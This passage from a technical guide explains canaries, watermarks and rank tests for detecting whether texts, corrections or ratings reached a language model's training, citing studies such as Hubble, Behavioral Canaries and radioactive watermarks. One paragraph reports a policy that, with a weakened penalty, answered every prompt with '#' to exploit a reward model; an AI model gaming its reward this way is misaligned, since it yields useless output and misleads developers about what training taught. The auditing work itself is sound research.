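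The other articles also tend to differ from the author's in age. WikiMIA, a well-known benchmark, counts Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as members and later articles as non-members. The model may predict a later article poorly because it describes, say, an election held after the model was trained, whether or not the model trained on any of the earlier articles. A membership test can then score well just by detecting differences in date. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) note in *Hubble* that most such tests do only slightly better than guessing when the data is split at random.

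Narrowing the time gap helps only a little. One group compared scientific papers from the month before and the month after the cutoff date of the model OpenLLaMA, and simple classifiers could no longer tell the two sets apart. But this works only for texts from around the cutoff, and the developer may have collected its scientific papers a year earlier, in which case none of the papers assumed to be in the training data were there.

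An author could also compare the published article with its unpublished drafts, but the final version is probably more polished, which might lower its loss even if the model wasn't trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, and that a company trained a model on none of her books. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", although the names are equally common in Britain, because its training data would include encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

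### Drawing the tag at random

Comparing names fails because people repeat the name that Rowling published. A meaningless tag that nobody reads avoids this problem. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced such tags in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) to measure whether models memorise secrets. They added sentences containing random numbers to training data, then compared the probability the trained model assigned to each inserted number with the probability it assigned to every other number of the same format. They also used the method on Smart Compose, a Google product trained on billions of sequences. Zhang and colleagues later set out the conditions under which the same procedure proves that a model trained on a text.

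Suppose the developer of the office assistant wants to know whether written corrections reach training at all:

1. Write a correction with a blank in it, such as "The account code for Marlow Paper is ___". Marlow Paper is an invented supplier.
2. List the N candidates for the blank. With three-digit codes, N is 1,000. Let a random number generator pick one, say 473.
3. Submit the correction with that code, and never release the other 999 versions. They are the unreleased canaries.
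4. After training, compute the model's loss on all 1,000 versions and sort them from lowest to highest. If the planted version ties with others, give it the worst of the tied positions.

If the correction never reached training, the model would have been the same whatever code the generator had picked. It may well have favourites, such as 123, but its ordering of the codes was fixed without regard to the draw. The draw was therefore equally likely to land on any position in the list, and

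$$P(\text{rank} \le k) \le \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{\text{rank}}{N}$$

If the planted code ranks third out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.003. The only randomness in this calculation comes from the random choice of which code to plant, so one trained model is enough, even if it behaves unusually.

Carlini and colleagues reported the same result on another scale, which they called exposure:

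$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

For rank 3 of 1,000, exposure is 9.97 − 1.58, or about 8.4 bits. Exposure is −log₂ p, so each further bit halves the p-value. Its maximum is log₂ N, so exposures from lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable. An exposure of 0 means that the planted tag came last, although *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) describes it as no memorisation. A model that hasn't learned the tag ranks it in the upper half of the list half the time, so the median exposure by chance is 1 bit.

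The length of the list also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 candidates, a planted tag that ranks first has a p-value of 0.05. If the list is too long to score in full, the tester can rank the planted tag among a random sample of unreleased tags.

The proof assumes that the draw was uniform and that it affected training only through the planted text. An employee who picks a code that "looks random" breaks the first condition, because the model may also assign higher probability to the numbers people tend to pick. The second fails if the code also enters the training data another way, such as in a company email. The low rank would then be evidence that the model was trained on text containing the code, but not that it was trained on the correction.

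### Twenty coin tosses

A single weak canary may rank 200th out of 1,000, which proves nothing. Many weak canaries together can prove a lot. Suppose the developer writes 20 corrections about 20 invented suppliers, each in two versions with different codes, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which version to submit. After training, a tester guesses that the version with the lower loss was the planted one. If no correction reached training, each guess is right with probability one half. The probability of at least 16 correct guesses is

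$$p = \frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{i=16}^{20}\binom{20}{i} = \frac{6{,}196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.006$$

This calculation assumes 20 separate tosses, none of which influences another toss or anything else in training. If the developer tossed once and submitted all the first versions on heads, there would be only one guess, and 20 correct answers would give a p-value of 0.5. The test is still valid if the model treats all 20 suppliers alike, because the randomness comes from the tosses. However, all the canaries share the random variation of one training run, so they can't show how much a second run would have retained.

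If training makes each guess right 60% of the time, a developer needs about 150 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make each canary easier to detect. Each canary was an ordinary text followed by a secret, usually a single token. They generated 1,000 canaries at a time, inserted half of them into the training data, and tried to tell the two halves apart by the model's loss. They fine-tuned ten models on two datasets, one of them a set of conversations, and each model saw each inserted canary about once. They set the detection threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of the canaries they had left out. At that threshold, a test no better than chance would also flag 1% of the inserted canaries.

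The table shows the share of planted canaries that the test detected in two of the models after they were fine-tuned on the conversations. In fine-tuning, a model often trains only on the answer, which here is the secret, whereas in pretraining it trains on the whole text.

| Secret | Qwen2.5-0.5B, secret only | Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole text | Llama-3.2-1B, secret only | Llama-3.2-1B, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
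| Random token | 4.2% | 0.8% | 44.2% | 1.6% |
| Rarest tokens in the data | 15.0% | 8.0% | 49.6% | 4.0% |
| Unlikely pair of tokens | 19.2% | 10.0% | 52.4% | 8.4% |
| Newly invented token | 49.6% | 13.2% | 28.2% | 0.8% |

Newly invented tokens work well in most of the models because each token has its own row of numbers in the model, and the first update to a previously untrained row is easy to notice. Llama is an exception, so no kind of secret is best for every model. When Panda and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the catch rate for new tokens in the Llama model rose from 28.2% to 54.6%, although the model got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer who planted random tokens in pretraining data, and whose model trained on each of them only once, would probably have found no sign of them.

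### Marks in published text

An author has no access to the company's training program, but can change the text before publishing it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested two ways of doing this in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. One appends the same random string to every document in a collection. The other replaces some letters with characters that look identical on screen but have different codes, so the model receives different tokens. The author draws a secret random seed that determines the string or the pattern of replacements, and later compares the model's loss on the published marks with its loss on marks from many other seeds.

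The published mark often beat every alternative the researchers sampled, so its rank alone could not show how strong the evidence was. They also reported how many standard deviations its loss lay from the alternatives' average. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more documents strengthened the result up to about 200 documents, with little gain beyond that. Longer strings also strengthened it, because a loss averaged over more tokens varies less from one string to the next.

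With a separate pattern of lookalikes for each word, the invisible mark was about as easy to detect as a random string 20 characters long. But when several authors used lookalikes independently, their marks weakened one another. The model's loss fell even on patterns that nobody had published, probably because the model had learned to predict lookalikes in general. This interference hardly affected random strings.

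Wei, Wang and Jia tested a much larger model, BLOOM-176B (176 billion weights), using marks that were already in its training data. The marks were SHA hashes, random-looking strings that a program computes from a file and that people often post on programming forums. The model showed clear signs of having trained on individual hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the data.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a way to mark documents using ordinary wording. A language model rewrites each document several times, each time with a different secret key that slightly favours certain words. The author publishes the version made with one key and keeps the others private. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the unpublished versions of the same documents, it probably trained on the published ones. The versions differ because of their keys, whereas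 an author's drafts would also differ in how finished they are.

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that detection can be hard in a model that memorises little. The researchers inserted sequences of 100 tokens 1,000 times each and detected them with an AUC of 0.748. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted sequence looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unplanted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Given one sequence of each kind, this test would pick the wrong one about a quarter of the time. With 20 such pairs, it would pick correctly 15 times on average, and 15 correct picks give a p-value of about 0.02. For long sequences repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for predictable text to 0.8 for unpredictable text. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original trap design doesn't rank the trap against random alternatives, so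 it doesn't limit the rate of false accusations.

### How many copies it takes

The Hubble models are the largest controlled experiment of this kind that anyone can download. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained a standard model and one whose data also contained book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts. They chose at random how often each text appeared, from zero to 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 documents that matched any of the texts, then inserted each copy between two existing documents.

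The texts that appeared zero times serve as unreleased canaries. This is how well the loss separates them from the inserted texts in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, measured as AUC:

| Copies in the data | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
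| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Text that appears once in the training data is almost undetectable, but 64 copies are unmistakable. A more refined score than plain loss raised the detection figure for 16 copies of a test question to 0.94 but did little for single copies. The number of copies needed also varies, since the same number left weaker traces in models trained on more text and stronger traces in larger models.

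### When the prompt already contains the tag

When the developer fine-tunes the assistant on corrected answers, it matters a great deal whether a canary's code also appears in the user's request. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues tested this in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study from October 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that the model has to sort by topic. In 64 canaries, the target answer also contained an invented customer name and a random four-digit code.

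Both arms trained the model to produce a four-digit code in its answer. The customer's message also contained the code in one arm, but had "[redacted]" instead in the other. For the test, the researchers removed the code from the message and ranked it among all 10,000 possible codes, which gives a maximum exposure of 13.29 bits.

Median exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances when the code was redacted during training. When the code was visible, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances, barely above the 1 bit expected by chance. The model had learned to copy the code from the message, and when the researchers put in a different code, it copied the new one every time. So it had produced the planted codes repeatedly in training without connecting them to the customers' names.

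In another experiment, a model that reads screenshots learned to type a code from the screen. At up to 16 appearances, codes whose characters were shown as binary numbers had more exposure than plainly visible codes and less than hidden ones. The developer should therefore keep the account code out of the user's request. If the real data they are worried about has secrets in the request, they should also plant canaries with the code in the request, and test the model with the code visible, hidden and replaced.

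Exposure also depended on the other canaries in the data. In GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every other canary also appeared four times. This rose to the maximum of 13.29 bits when the data included canaries that appeared more often, though the comparison isn't clean because the second run contained more canary examples in total. In the screenshot experiment, the researchers added other canaries while keeping the tested ones and their positions fixed, and the median exposure after one appearance rose from 4.11 to 6.99 bits. The Hubble researchers saw little interference between their book passages, biographies and test questions, which resembled each other much less than the codes did. Such interference doesn't invalidate the p-value, but a finding that four appearances are enough may hold only for one particular mixture of canaries.

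### The BIG-bench string

The best-known canary has a different purpose, which is to help developers keep tests out of their training data. It comes from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, published in 2022. The BIG-bench files contain a notice that benchmark data should not appear in training data, followed by a long random identifier. The identifier is public and the same in every file, so developers can search for that one string and delete every document that contains it.

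If a model can complete the identifier from the first few characters, it almost certainly trained on some text that contained it, because it couldn't guess so many random characters. But the completion doesn't reveal which text. Every task file has the same identifier, so this test can't distinguish a model that trained on one file from a model that trained on all of them. People also copy the string into discussions, articles and the code of filtering programs, and a model could have learned it from any of these without training on any test questions. The same problem arose with Harry Potter. Zhang and colleagues require a tag that doesn't influence other texts, and a string that has been copied so widely can't meet that condition.

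A model that hasn't learned the identifier may still have been trained on the test questions, because a website may have reposted them without the notice or a cleaning program may have removed only that line. To find out which files reached training, the publisher would have to give each file its own random tag, keep the unused alternatives private and avoid drawing attention to any of the tags. Each file could also include a shared public string for filtering.

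### Losing the tag on the way

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is a particular threat to canaries because most of them depend on repetition. If it reduces 64 copies of a biography to one, the AUC in the Hubble table falls from 1.00 to 0.54, and a tester may wrongly conclude that the channel is closed. One response is to vary the copies, as in the "fuzzy" traps described in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), where another language model changes some of the words in each copy. There is some evidence that varied copies can still leave a trace. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained a model on paraphrased biographies, and it could still supply personal details about the people in them. A developer who varies the planted copies needs to vary the unreleased ones in the same way.

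Quality filters may remove a canary, since a page that ends in random characters looks like damaged text. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the canary in a web page's code, where readers won't see it, but a program that extracts only visible text would drop it. Wei, Wang and Jia assume that preprocessing leaves their marks intact. An author who marks a text can't check this, but a developer can search the final training files and count how many canaries survived. If a test finds no trace of the canaries in the model, the count shows whether filtering removed them or the model failed to learn them.

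The opposite error occurs when a model has learned a tag from a copy elsewhere. Somebody may have quoted the document, so a model's knowledge of the tag doesn't prove that it trained on a particular file or channel. Besides canaries, Zhang and colleagues accept word-for-word reproduction of a long, unpredictable passage as proof of training, and such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But Liu and colleagues found that training on near-duplicates of a passage can be enough for a model to complete it. Extraction can therefore show that a model trained on a text or its close relatives, but not where they came from. Putting a different random tag in each copy of the document can show which copy was the source.

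Training can also erase a tag that it had once learned. When the Hubble researchers inserted their texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than if they had spread them evenly. Late placement isn't always better, however. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B each code eight times, either early, in the middle or late in fine-tuning:

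| Learning rate | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 bits | 8.74 bits | 13.29 bits |
| Falling during training | 8.76 bits | 8.16 bits | 1.32 bits |

When the learning rate falls during training, late examples have little effect on the weights. A developer who tested only late canaries in that run would have seen a result close to chance and might have concluded that the channel was inactive. It is safer to spread canaries over the whole run and test saved checkpoints soon after the canaries appear.

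Finally, a canary can be so odd that it exaggerates how much a model retains. Panda and colleagues chose secrets that were as improbable as possible under the model, to measure the worst case. They argue that developers who plant random tokens underestimate what their models can leak. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes the trade-off and notes that canaries closer to the real data may better reassure users that data like theirs is safe. Odd canaries are suited to testing whether a channel reaches training, where a sensitive tracer helps. To measure how much of an ordinary correction the model will retain, the developer should use canaries that read like corrections.

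If the company has a model write synthetic examples based on users' documents and trains the assistant only on those examples, even a good canary, such as the account code, may never appear in the training data. *The Canary's Echo* reports that canaries designed for testing a model directly work less well when the tester sees only synthetic text the model wrote.

### A remembered code and a better assistant

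A rank of 3 out of 1,000 shows that a correction changed the model's weights enough to affect its loss on one sentence. That counts as influence, but on a behaviour that is of no use to anyone. The developer can't use the code for Marlow Paper to answer the original question about spreadsheet formulas and invoices.

Hubble models trained on test questions memorized them, mostly without learning the skills the tests measure. A single copy of a question in the data was enough to raise accuracy on the inserted questions in three of the tests. On held-back questions from the same tests, these models did no better than the standard ones, apart from small gains on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and in some settings of HellaSwag. They did worse on held-back questions from WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. When the researchers inserted WinoGrande questions as multiple choice and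 then tested the same questions as fill-in-the-blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

A canary test can also fail even though the channel influenced the model. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiment, the model that saw the codes in its prompts learned to reliably copy whatever code the message contained, but an exposure test on the planted codes found almost no trace of this behaviour. Similarly, the corrections might have taught the assistant to skip blank rows without it memorising any of the account codes.

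Tags are most useful alongside a test of skills, such as the comparison of treated and held-out regions. If the planted codes rank near the top but spreadsheet scores don't move, the corrections are reaching the weights, and the developer should look at what the model is learning from them. If the codes don't rank high and the scores don't move either, the developer should first check whether the corrections got through the filters. A thumbs-up has no text to hide a code in, so canaries for ratings have to use the behaviour itself as the tag.

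## Canary classes in ratings and rewards

Fine-tuning on a correction makes its exact tokens more probable, including any account code. But ratings usually affect the policy only through a reward model's scores. The policy then never trains on the rated text, so it can learn the raters' preferences without retaining any string from that text.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, compared the two routes in a 1.8-billion-weight Gemini model that completes Python code. When they fine-tuned the model directly on a set of synthetic programs, it memorised 17.6% of them. When they used the same programs only to train the reward model, the policy memorised 0.9%. They also added invented file paths, which looked like personal data, to examples with positive labels. The model reproduced these paths in 50% of completions after direct fine-tuning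 and in none after reinforcement learning. The reward model had clearly learned to score the planted examples highly, so the paths failed to pass from the reward model to the policy.

In one run, the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the policy ended up answering every prompt with "#", which starts a comment in Python. The reward model had probably come to favour comments, because they made up 40% to 50% of the lines in one part of the data, where every example had a positive label. The policy learned an exaggerated preference from the data but hardly any of its text.

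Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Two Gemma models trained with one such method memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs, but only 0.6% of the examples with planted paths. Anyone planning a text canary therefore needs to know how the developer uses the ratings.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, found a similar split when the reward came from an automatic check of the final answer. They included 64 mathematics problems among 640 GRPO prompts and held out 64 others. After two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, the model's loss on the reference solutions separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.908. After reinforcement learning, the AUC was 0.494, no better than chance, but the accuracy gap between the two sets had grown from 0.9 to 8.2 points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9). *Auditing Data Membership in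 Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also reports that this kind of training shows up more in how a model responds to a prompt than in how well it predicts a fixed text.

### A marker, an instruction and a habit

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, designed a canary for this situation. They wanted to know whether an outsider could catch a provider that promises not to train on users' uploaded documents and does so anyway. A compliant provider trains on the query, the answer and the rating, while a violating one trains on the document as well. The auditor plants a behavioural canary, which links a cue in the document to a distinctive habit in the answer:

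1. Near the start of a document, insert a marker that consists of the words "Protocol Marker" and a random code.
2. Add an instruction to the query: if the document contains this marker, put a certain string after the first clause of the answer.
3. Obtain an answer with the string, which can be a row of emoji, repeated punctuation such as "!?!?!?", or a "signature" of random capital letters.
4. Rate answers to marked documents slightly higher if they contain the string and slightly lower if they don't.

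The policy needs the instruction because reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes, and the policy would almost never write a random string without being told to. A common word such as "VERIFIED" would appear often enough, but it would be hard to train the reward model to connect it with the marker. The string and the marker also share no tokens, because otherwise the policy might learn to copy from the document.

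A program simulated the ratings. It removed the string before judging an answer's format and its overlap with the document, then gave a positive rating with probability 0.6 to a good answer and 0.4 to a poor one. The bias for or against the string was at most 0.1. If marked documents had earned better ratings overall, the models might have differed for that reason alone, so the program continually adjusted the ratings to keep the average rewards for marked and unmarked documents close.

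The researchers used separate documents to train the reward model, train the policy and run the test, which means that a reaction to the marker in the test can't come from remembering a particular document. They took each test document with and without the marker, kept the query the same, and compared the probability of the string at the same point in the answer:

$$s = \text{average of } \left[\log p(m \mid d_{\text{marked}}, q, a) - \log p(m \mid d, q, a)\right]$$

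m is the string, d the document, q the query and a the beginning of the answer. A positive s means the marker makes the string more likely.

### One hundred trained models

For each of two tasks, the researchers trained 100 policies, 50 with the documents and 50 without. Canaries made up 1% of the examples. They set the detection threshold so that 10% of the compliant policies exceeded it. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals:

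| Task | AUC | Violating policies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 0.756 (0.665 to 0.842) | 67% (33% to 77%) |
| Meeting summaries | 0.762 (0.682 to 0.844) | 60% (43% to 71%) |

A text canary, a random string of ten tokens in the document, had an AUC of 0.537 (0.412 to 0.658) with 30 policies of each kind. It detected 10% of the violating policies, the same as its false-positive rate. The researchers' own test also had an AUC close to 0.5 when they planted no behavioural canaries.

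The marker had a real but small effect on behaviour. It made the string roughly 8% more likely on the first task (average s about 0.08) and 13% more likely on the second (average s about 0.12). The effect was clear in some of the violating policies but not detectable in others.

Chen and colleagues estimate that 17% to 23% of the reward model's preference for the string reached the policy. This percentage is hard to interpret because it is a change in log-probability divided by a difference in reward points, so doubling the scale of the rewards would halve it.

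The effect was strong when canaries made up 1% of the data, weaker at 0.5% and close to zero at 0.1%. Signatures produced the largest effect, followed by emoji and then punctuation. The effect was slightly larger with GRPO than with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). Two base models, with about 1.5 and 2 billion weights, gave similar results. Adding canaries to the data hardly changed scores on the tasks themselves.

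These doses refer to the data that remain after filtering, and the experiment had no realistic filter. It also doesn't show whether the effect depends on the share of canaries or their number, which matters a great deal to an auditor when a provider has millions of ratings.

The test also needs the model's token probabilities, which not every provider reveals. Suppose an auditor can see only the generated text, and a habit appears in 10% of answers without the marker. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% relative increase in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor would need about 17,000 answers for each version of the document. If the habit appeared in only 0.1% of answers, the auditor would need nearly two million.

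### When violations are rare

A detection rate of 67% with 10% false positives sounds fairly reliable, but the meaning of a positive result depends on how many providers violate their policy. Precision is the share of flagged models that really are violating:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.67\,\pi}{0.67\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)}$$

where π is the share of all models that violate the policy. Imagine that auditors test 2,000 models. If half of them are violating, the test flags 670 violating models and 100 compliant ones, and precision is 87%. If only 5% are violating, it flags 67 violating models and 190 compliant ones, and precision is 26%. Nearly three out of four accusations would then be false.

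The reliability of a negative result also depends on the share of models that are violating. If that share is half, about 27% of the models that pass the test are violating.

A second positive result helps if it comes from a newly trained model. If 5% of providers violate the policy, a provider whose next model is also flagged has about a 70% chance of being a violator, assuming it did not change its practice and the errors in the two tests are independent. Testing the first model again would add much less, because any peculiarity of that training run would affect both results.

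Lowering the false-positive rate would help even more. Chen and colleagues report about the same detection rate with a threshold that allowed only 1% false positives. At that false-positive rate, precision would rise from 26% to 78%. But 50 compliant policies are too few to establish such a low rate. Even if none of the 50 crossed a threshold fixed beforehand, the true rate could be almost 6%. For the threshold they used, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 22%, and a rate of 22% would lower precision to about 14%.

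### A comparison inside one model

An outside auditor doesn't have 50 compliant policies from the provider and can't train any without the provider's data and recipe. Setting the threshold at zero doesn't solve this, because a compliant model might still be slightly more likely to write random capitals after reading a marker that contains some.

Unreleased canaries could provide the missing comparison. The auditor draws 100 markers, picks one at random to plant, and later computes s for all 100 on the same model. If the planted marker has the highest score, the p-value is 1/100, as in the rank test for account codes. This holds even if the model reacts to markers in general. Nobody seems to have tried this with ratings, so the proposal extrapolates from the text experiments.

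The closest existing experiment is by Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, who wanted to detect models trained on test questions. They added trigger phrases to a tenth of the questions in a multiple-choice test and randomly drew one of ten answer options for each phrase as its "correct" answer. A model that has never trained on the test has a one-in-ten chance of favouring the drawn option for any given phrase. With eight phrases, the probability of at least seven matches is

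$$8 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9 + 0.1^8 = 7.3 \times 10^{-7}$$

All five models the researchers fine-tuned on the test matched seven or eight phrases, while the same models without that training matched none or one. The test needs only one model and its visible answers. However, these models were trained directly and heavily on the planted answers, so the result doesn't show that ratings would affect a model enough for the test to detect.

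Low doses are a serious problem for ratings. If 20 planted markers shared 1% of the data, each would make up only 0.05%, less than the dose at which Chen and colleagues found almost no effect. Planting one or a few markers and comparing them with many unreleased ones is better, because unreleased markers take up no data.

The model may also learn to produce the string after any marker of the same form. The string would then become more likely after unreleased markers too, so the comparison would understate the influence, just as spillover shrinks the contrast between skill regions. The auditor can check for this by including unreleased cues that look quite different from the markers.

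The auditor could also falsely accuse a compliant provider. The instruction in the query quotes both the marker and the string, and even a compliant provider trains on queries, so the planted marker could outscore the others when no document reached training. The auditor could put the instruction in the document instead, so that a compliant provider never trains on the marker.

### Classes for the office assistant

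The developer of the office assistant has more control than an outside auditor. Suppose users can rate answers thumbs up or thumbs down, and the developer trains a reward model on 100,000 rated answers a year. It creates project documents, each with a random file number, and uses test accounts to ask the assistant to summarise them. The habit is to end the summary with the line "End of file note".

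A canary class is a group of canaries with the same tag and treatment. Here each planted class has one file number as its tag, and the developer draws lots to decide which number goes to which class:

| Class | Treatment | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ratings, 1% dose | Test accounts rate summaries with the closing line higher | The ratings taught the habit |
| Neutral ratings, 1% dose | The documents and summaries are similar, but the ratings ignore the line | The model learned the line from the text |
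| Unreleased | The file numbers never enter any channel | The model reacts to any file number |
| Known channel, 1% dose | The developer puts favourable ratings directly into the reward model's data | The canary is too weak to detect |
| Other doses | Favourable ratings make up 0.25%, 0.5% or 2% of the data | One file number happened to have an odd effect |

Suppose the average score is 0.01 for the unreleased numbers, 0.03 for neutral ratings, 0.09 for favourable ratings and 0.12 for the known channel. The 0.06 difference between favourable and neutral ratings estimates the influence of the ratings. The 0.02 difference between neutral ratings and unreleased numbers may come from the text, for example because the developer also fine-tunes the model on logged answers. The favourable and neutral classes need the same average rating, or the comparison will include any effect of earning more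 reward overall.

Each planted class has only one file number, so its score partly reflects the peculiarities of that number. The spread of scores among the unreleased numbers shows how large these effects typically are. If the unreleased scores range from −0.04 to 0.06, the developer shouldn't draw conclusions from a gap of 0.02. Repeating the experiment with newly drawn numbers in the next training round would make the estimates more reliable.

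The known channel matters most when the favourable class shows no effect. If the known channel shows an effect in that case, the product's ratings probably got lost in collection or filtering. If neither shows an effect, the canary was too weak and the developer has learned nothing about the product's ratings. The known channel must also use ratings, because fine-tuning examples leave a much stronger trace and would make the test seem more sensitive to ratings than it is.

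Varying the dose gives a further check, because any influence of the ratings should generally grow with the number of favourable ones. It also shows roughly how many ratings it takes to produce a visible effect. Together, these classes would make 5.75% of the rated answers artificial, well above the 1% that hardly changed task scores in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so the developer may prefer to spread them over several training rounds.

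### Canaries that pass through synthetic text

Suppose the developer fine-tunes a writing model on confidential customer emails, has it write synthetic emails, and trains the assistant only on those. *The Canary's Echo* tests how much of a canary remains in such synthetic text. The researchers inserted about half of 1,000 canaries, twelve times each, into a dataset of film reviews or news articles, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the resulting dataset. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

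To look for the canaries in the synthetic text, the researchers counted how often one word follows another, used the counts to calculate each canary's probability, and compared the result with the same calculation for four reference models. The table gives the AUC when the tester has the fine-tuned model itself and when the tester has only its text:

| Canary | With the model | With only the synthetic text |
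|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Unusual text among film reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| Ordinary news | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Unusual text among news | 0.996 | 0.654 |

The unusual canaries were easier to detect in the model but harder in the synthetic text it wrote, because a model asked for a film review is unlikely to produce strange text, even if it has memorised some. Canaries made of nearly random tokens were almost undetectable in the synthetic text. The standard unusual canaries needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable in the synthetic text as in the model.

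The writing model rarely copied a canary. On average, 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews when the model had trained on it, and 28.0 when it had not. A search for the account code would miss such a small shift. Text that looks clean can still contain a trace, as the subliminal learning experiments also showed when a preference for cats passed through filtered lists of numbers.

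The researchers therefore began each canary with ordinary text, which the model is likely to reproduce, and ended it with unusual text, which the model is likely to memorise. With film reviews, canaries of 30 ordinary words followed by 20 unusual ones raised the AUC to 0.760, compared with 0.673 for fully unusual canaries and 0.741 for ordinary ones. The gain was smaller with news, where canaries that began with ten ordinary words did worse than fully unusual ones.

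Their experiment ends with the synthetic text. The office assistant would be a second model trained on that text, so the trace could weaken further. The developer can look for the canaries in both the synthetic emails and the assistant. If only the emails contain a trace, it disappeared during the second training stage. Each reference model in their experiment trained on half of the canaries, which a developer can arrange but an outsider usually can't.

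### Watermarks in another model's training data

A company can also watermark everything its model writes. In a common type of watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random "green" part of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but somebody with the key can count the green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a second model trained on such text picks up some of the preference for green tokens.

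"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" describes an experiment in which Llama-2-chat wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, using a watermark that favored a "green" quarter of the vocabulary at each step. An older Llama model was fine-tuned on mixtures of this text and unmarked text. It was then given other watermarked passages, and the test counted how often its top prediction for the next token was green. When 5% of the fine-tuning data had the watermark, the p-value was below 0.00001. Because the test counts so many tokens, a small excess of green ones can produce such a p-value. With 225,000 tokens, a green share of 25.4% instead of the 25% expected by chance is enough.

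If the tester could see only the model's answers, at least 10% of the data had to be watermarked, unless the company had kept the exact texts that the other developer used, in which case 1% was enough.

The test can wrongly flag a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text if the tester counts repeated tokens. A model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt, and if the prompt has a watermark, the copied tokens are often green. Sander and colleagues tested such models through their answers, and the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when they counted these copies and other repetitions. After they removed them, it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give.

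*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another source of false alarms. The calculation is valid only if the watermark influences individual tokens. If the watermark instead selects among longer pieces of text, a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text but has similar language habits may also predict too many green tokens.

Further training can also weaken the trace. When the researchers fine-tuned a marked model again on human-written text, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

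Later methods need less access or leave more of the text intact. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) make small edits to text so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. They detected fine-tuning on the edited text from a model's answers alone (p < 0.01), even when that text made up less than 5% of the tokens. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes how a company can use a stand-in model to design a watermark for its outputs when it doesn't know which model will train on them.

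A watermark can show whose text a model trained on, but not how that text entered the training data. The other developer may have collected it deliberately, or hired people who secretly used a chatbot for their work. The office assistant's developer has the same problem when the old assistant's answers reach the new one through several channels. They could give the old assistant a different watermark key for each channel, such as one for logged conversations and another for synthetic training examples, and leave some keys unused. Each channel's key then serves as the tag of a canary class, and the unused keys take the place of unreleased canaries.

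## Run-to-run variation and what a null result rules out

Any of these designs can produce a null result. The held-out regions may gain as much as the treated ones, or the planted file numbers may score no higher than the unreleased ones. Before concluding that the channel has no influence, the developer needs to know how large an influence the experiment could have missed. That depends heavily on run-to-run variation, which is how much models differ when trained by the same recipe with different random seeds or data order.

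### A longer test does not replace a second run

The assistant's two-point gain from the corrections, measured on 6,000 tasks, had a p-value of about 0.02 when only the choice of tasks varied. Suppose that scores from the same recipe also vary from run to run with a standard deviation σ of 1 point. The standard error of the difference between two single runs is then

$$\sqrt{2\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{a(1-a)}{m}\right)}$$

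where a is the accuracy and m the number of tasks. This comes to 1.65 points. The p-value rises to about 0.23, and the 95% interval now runs from −1.2 to 5.2 points.

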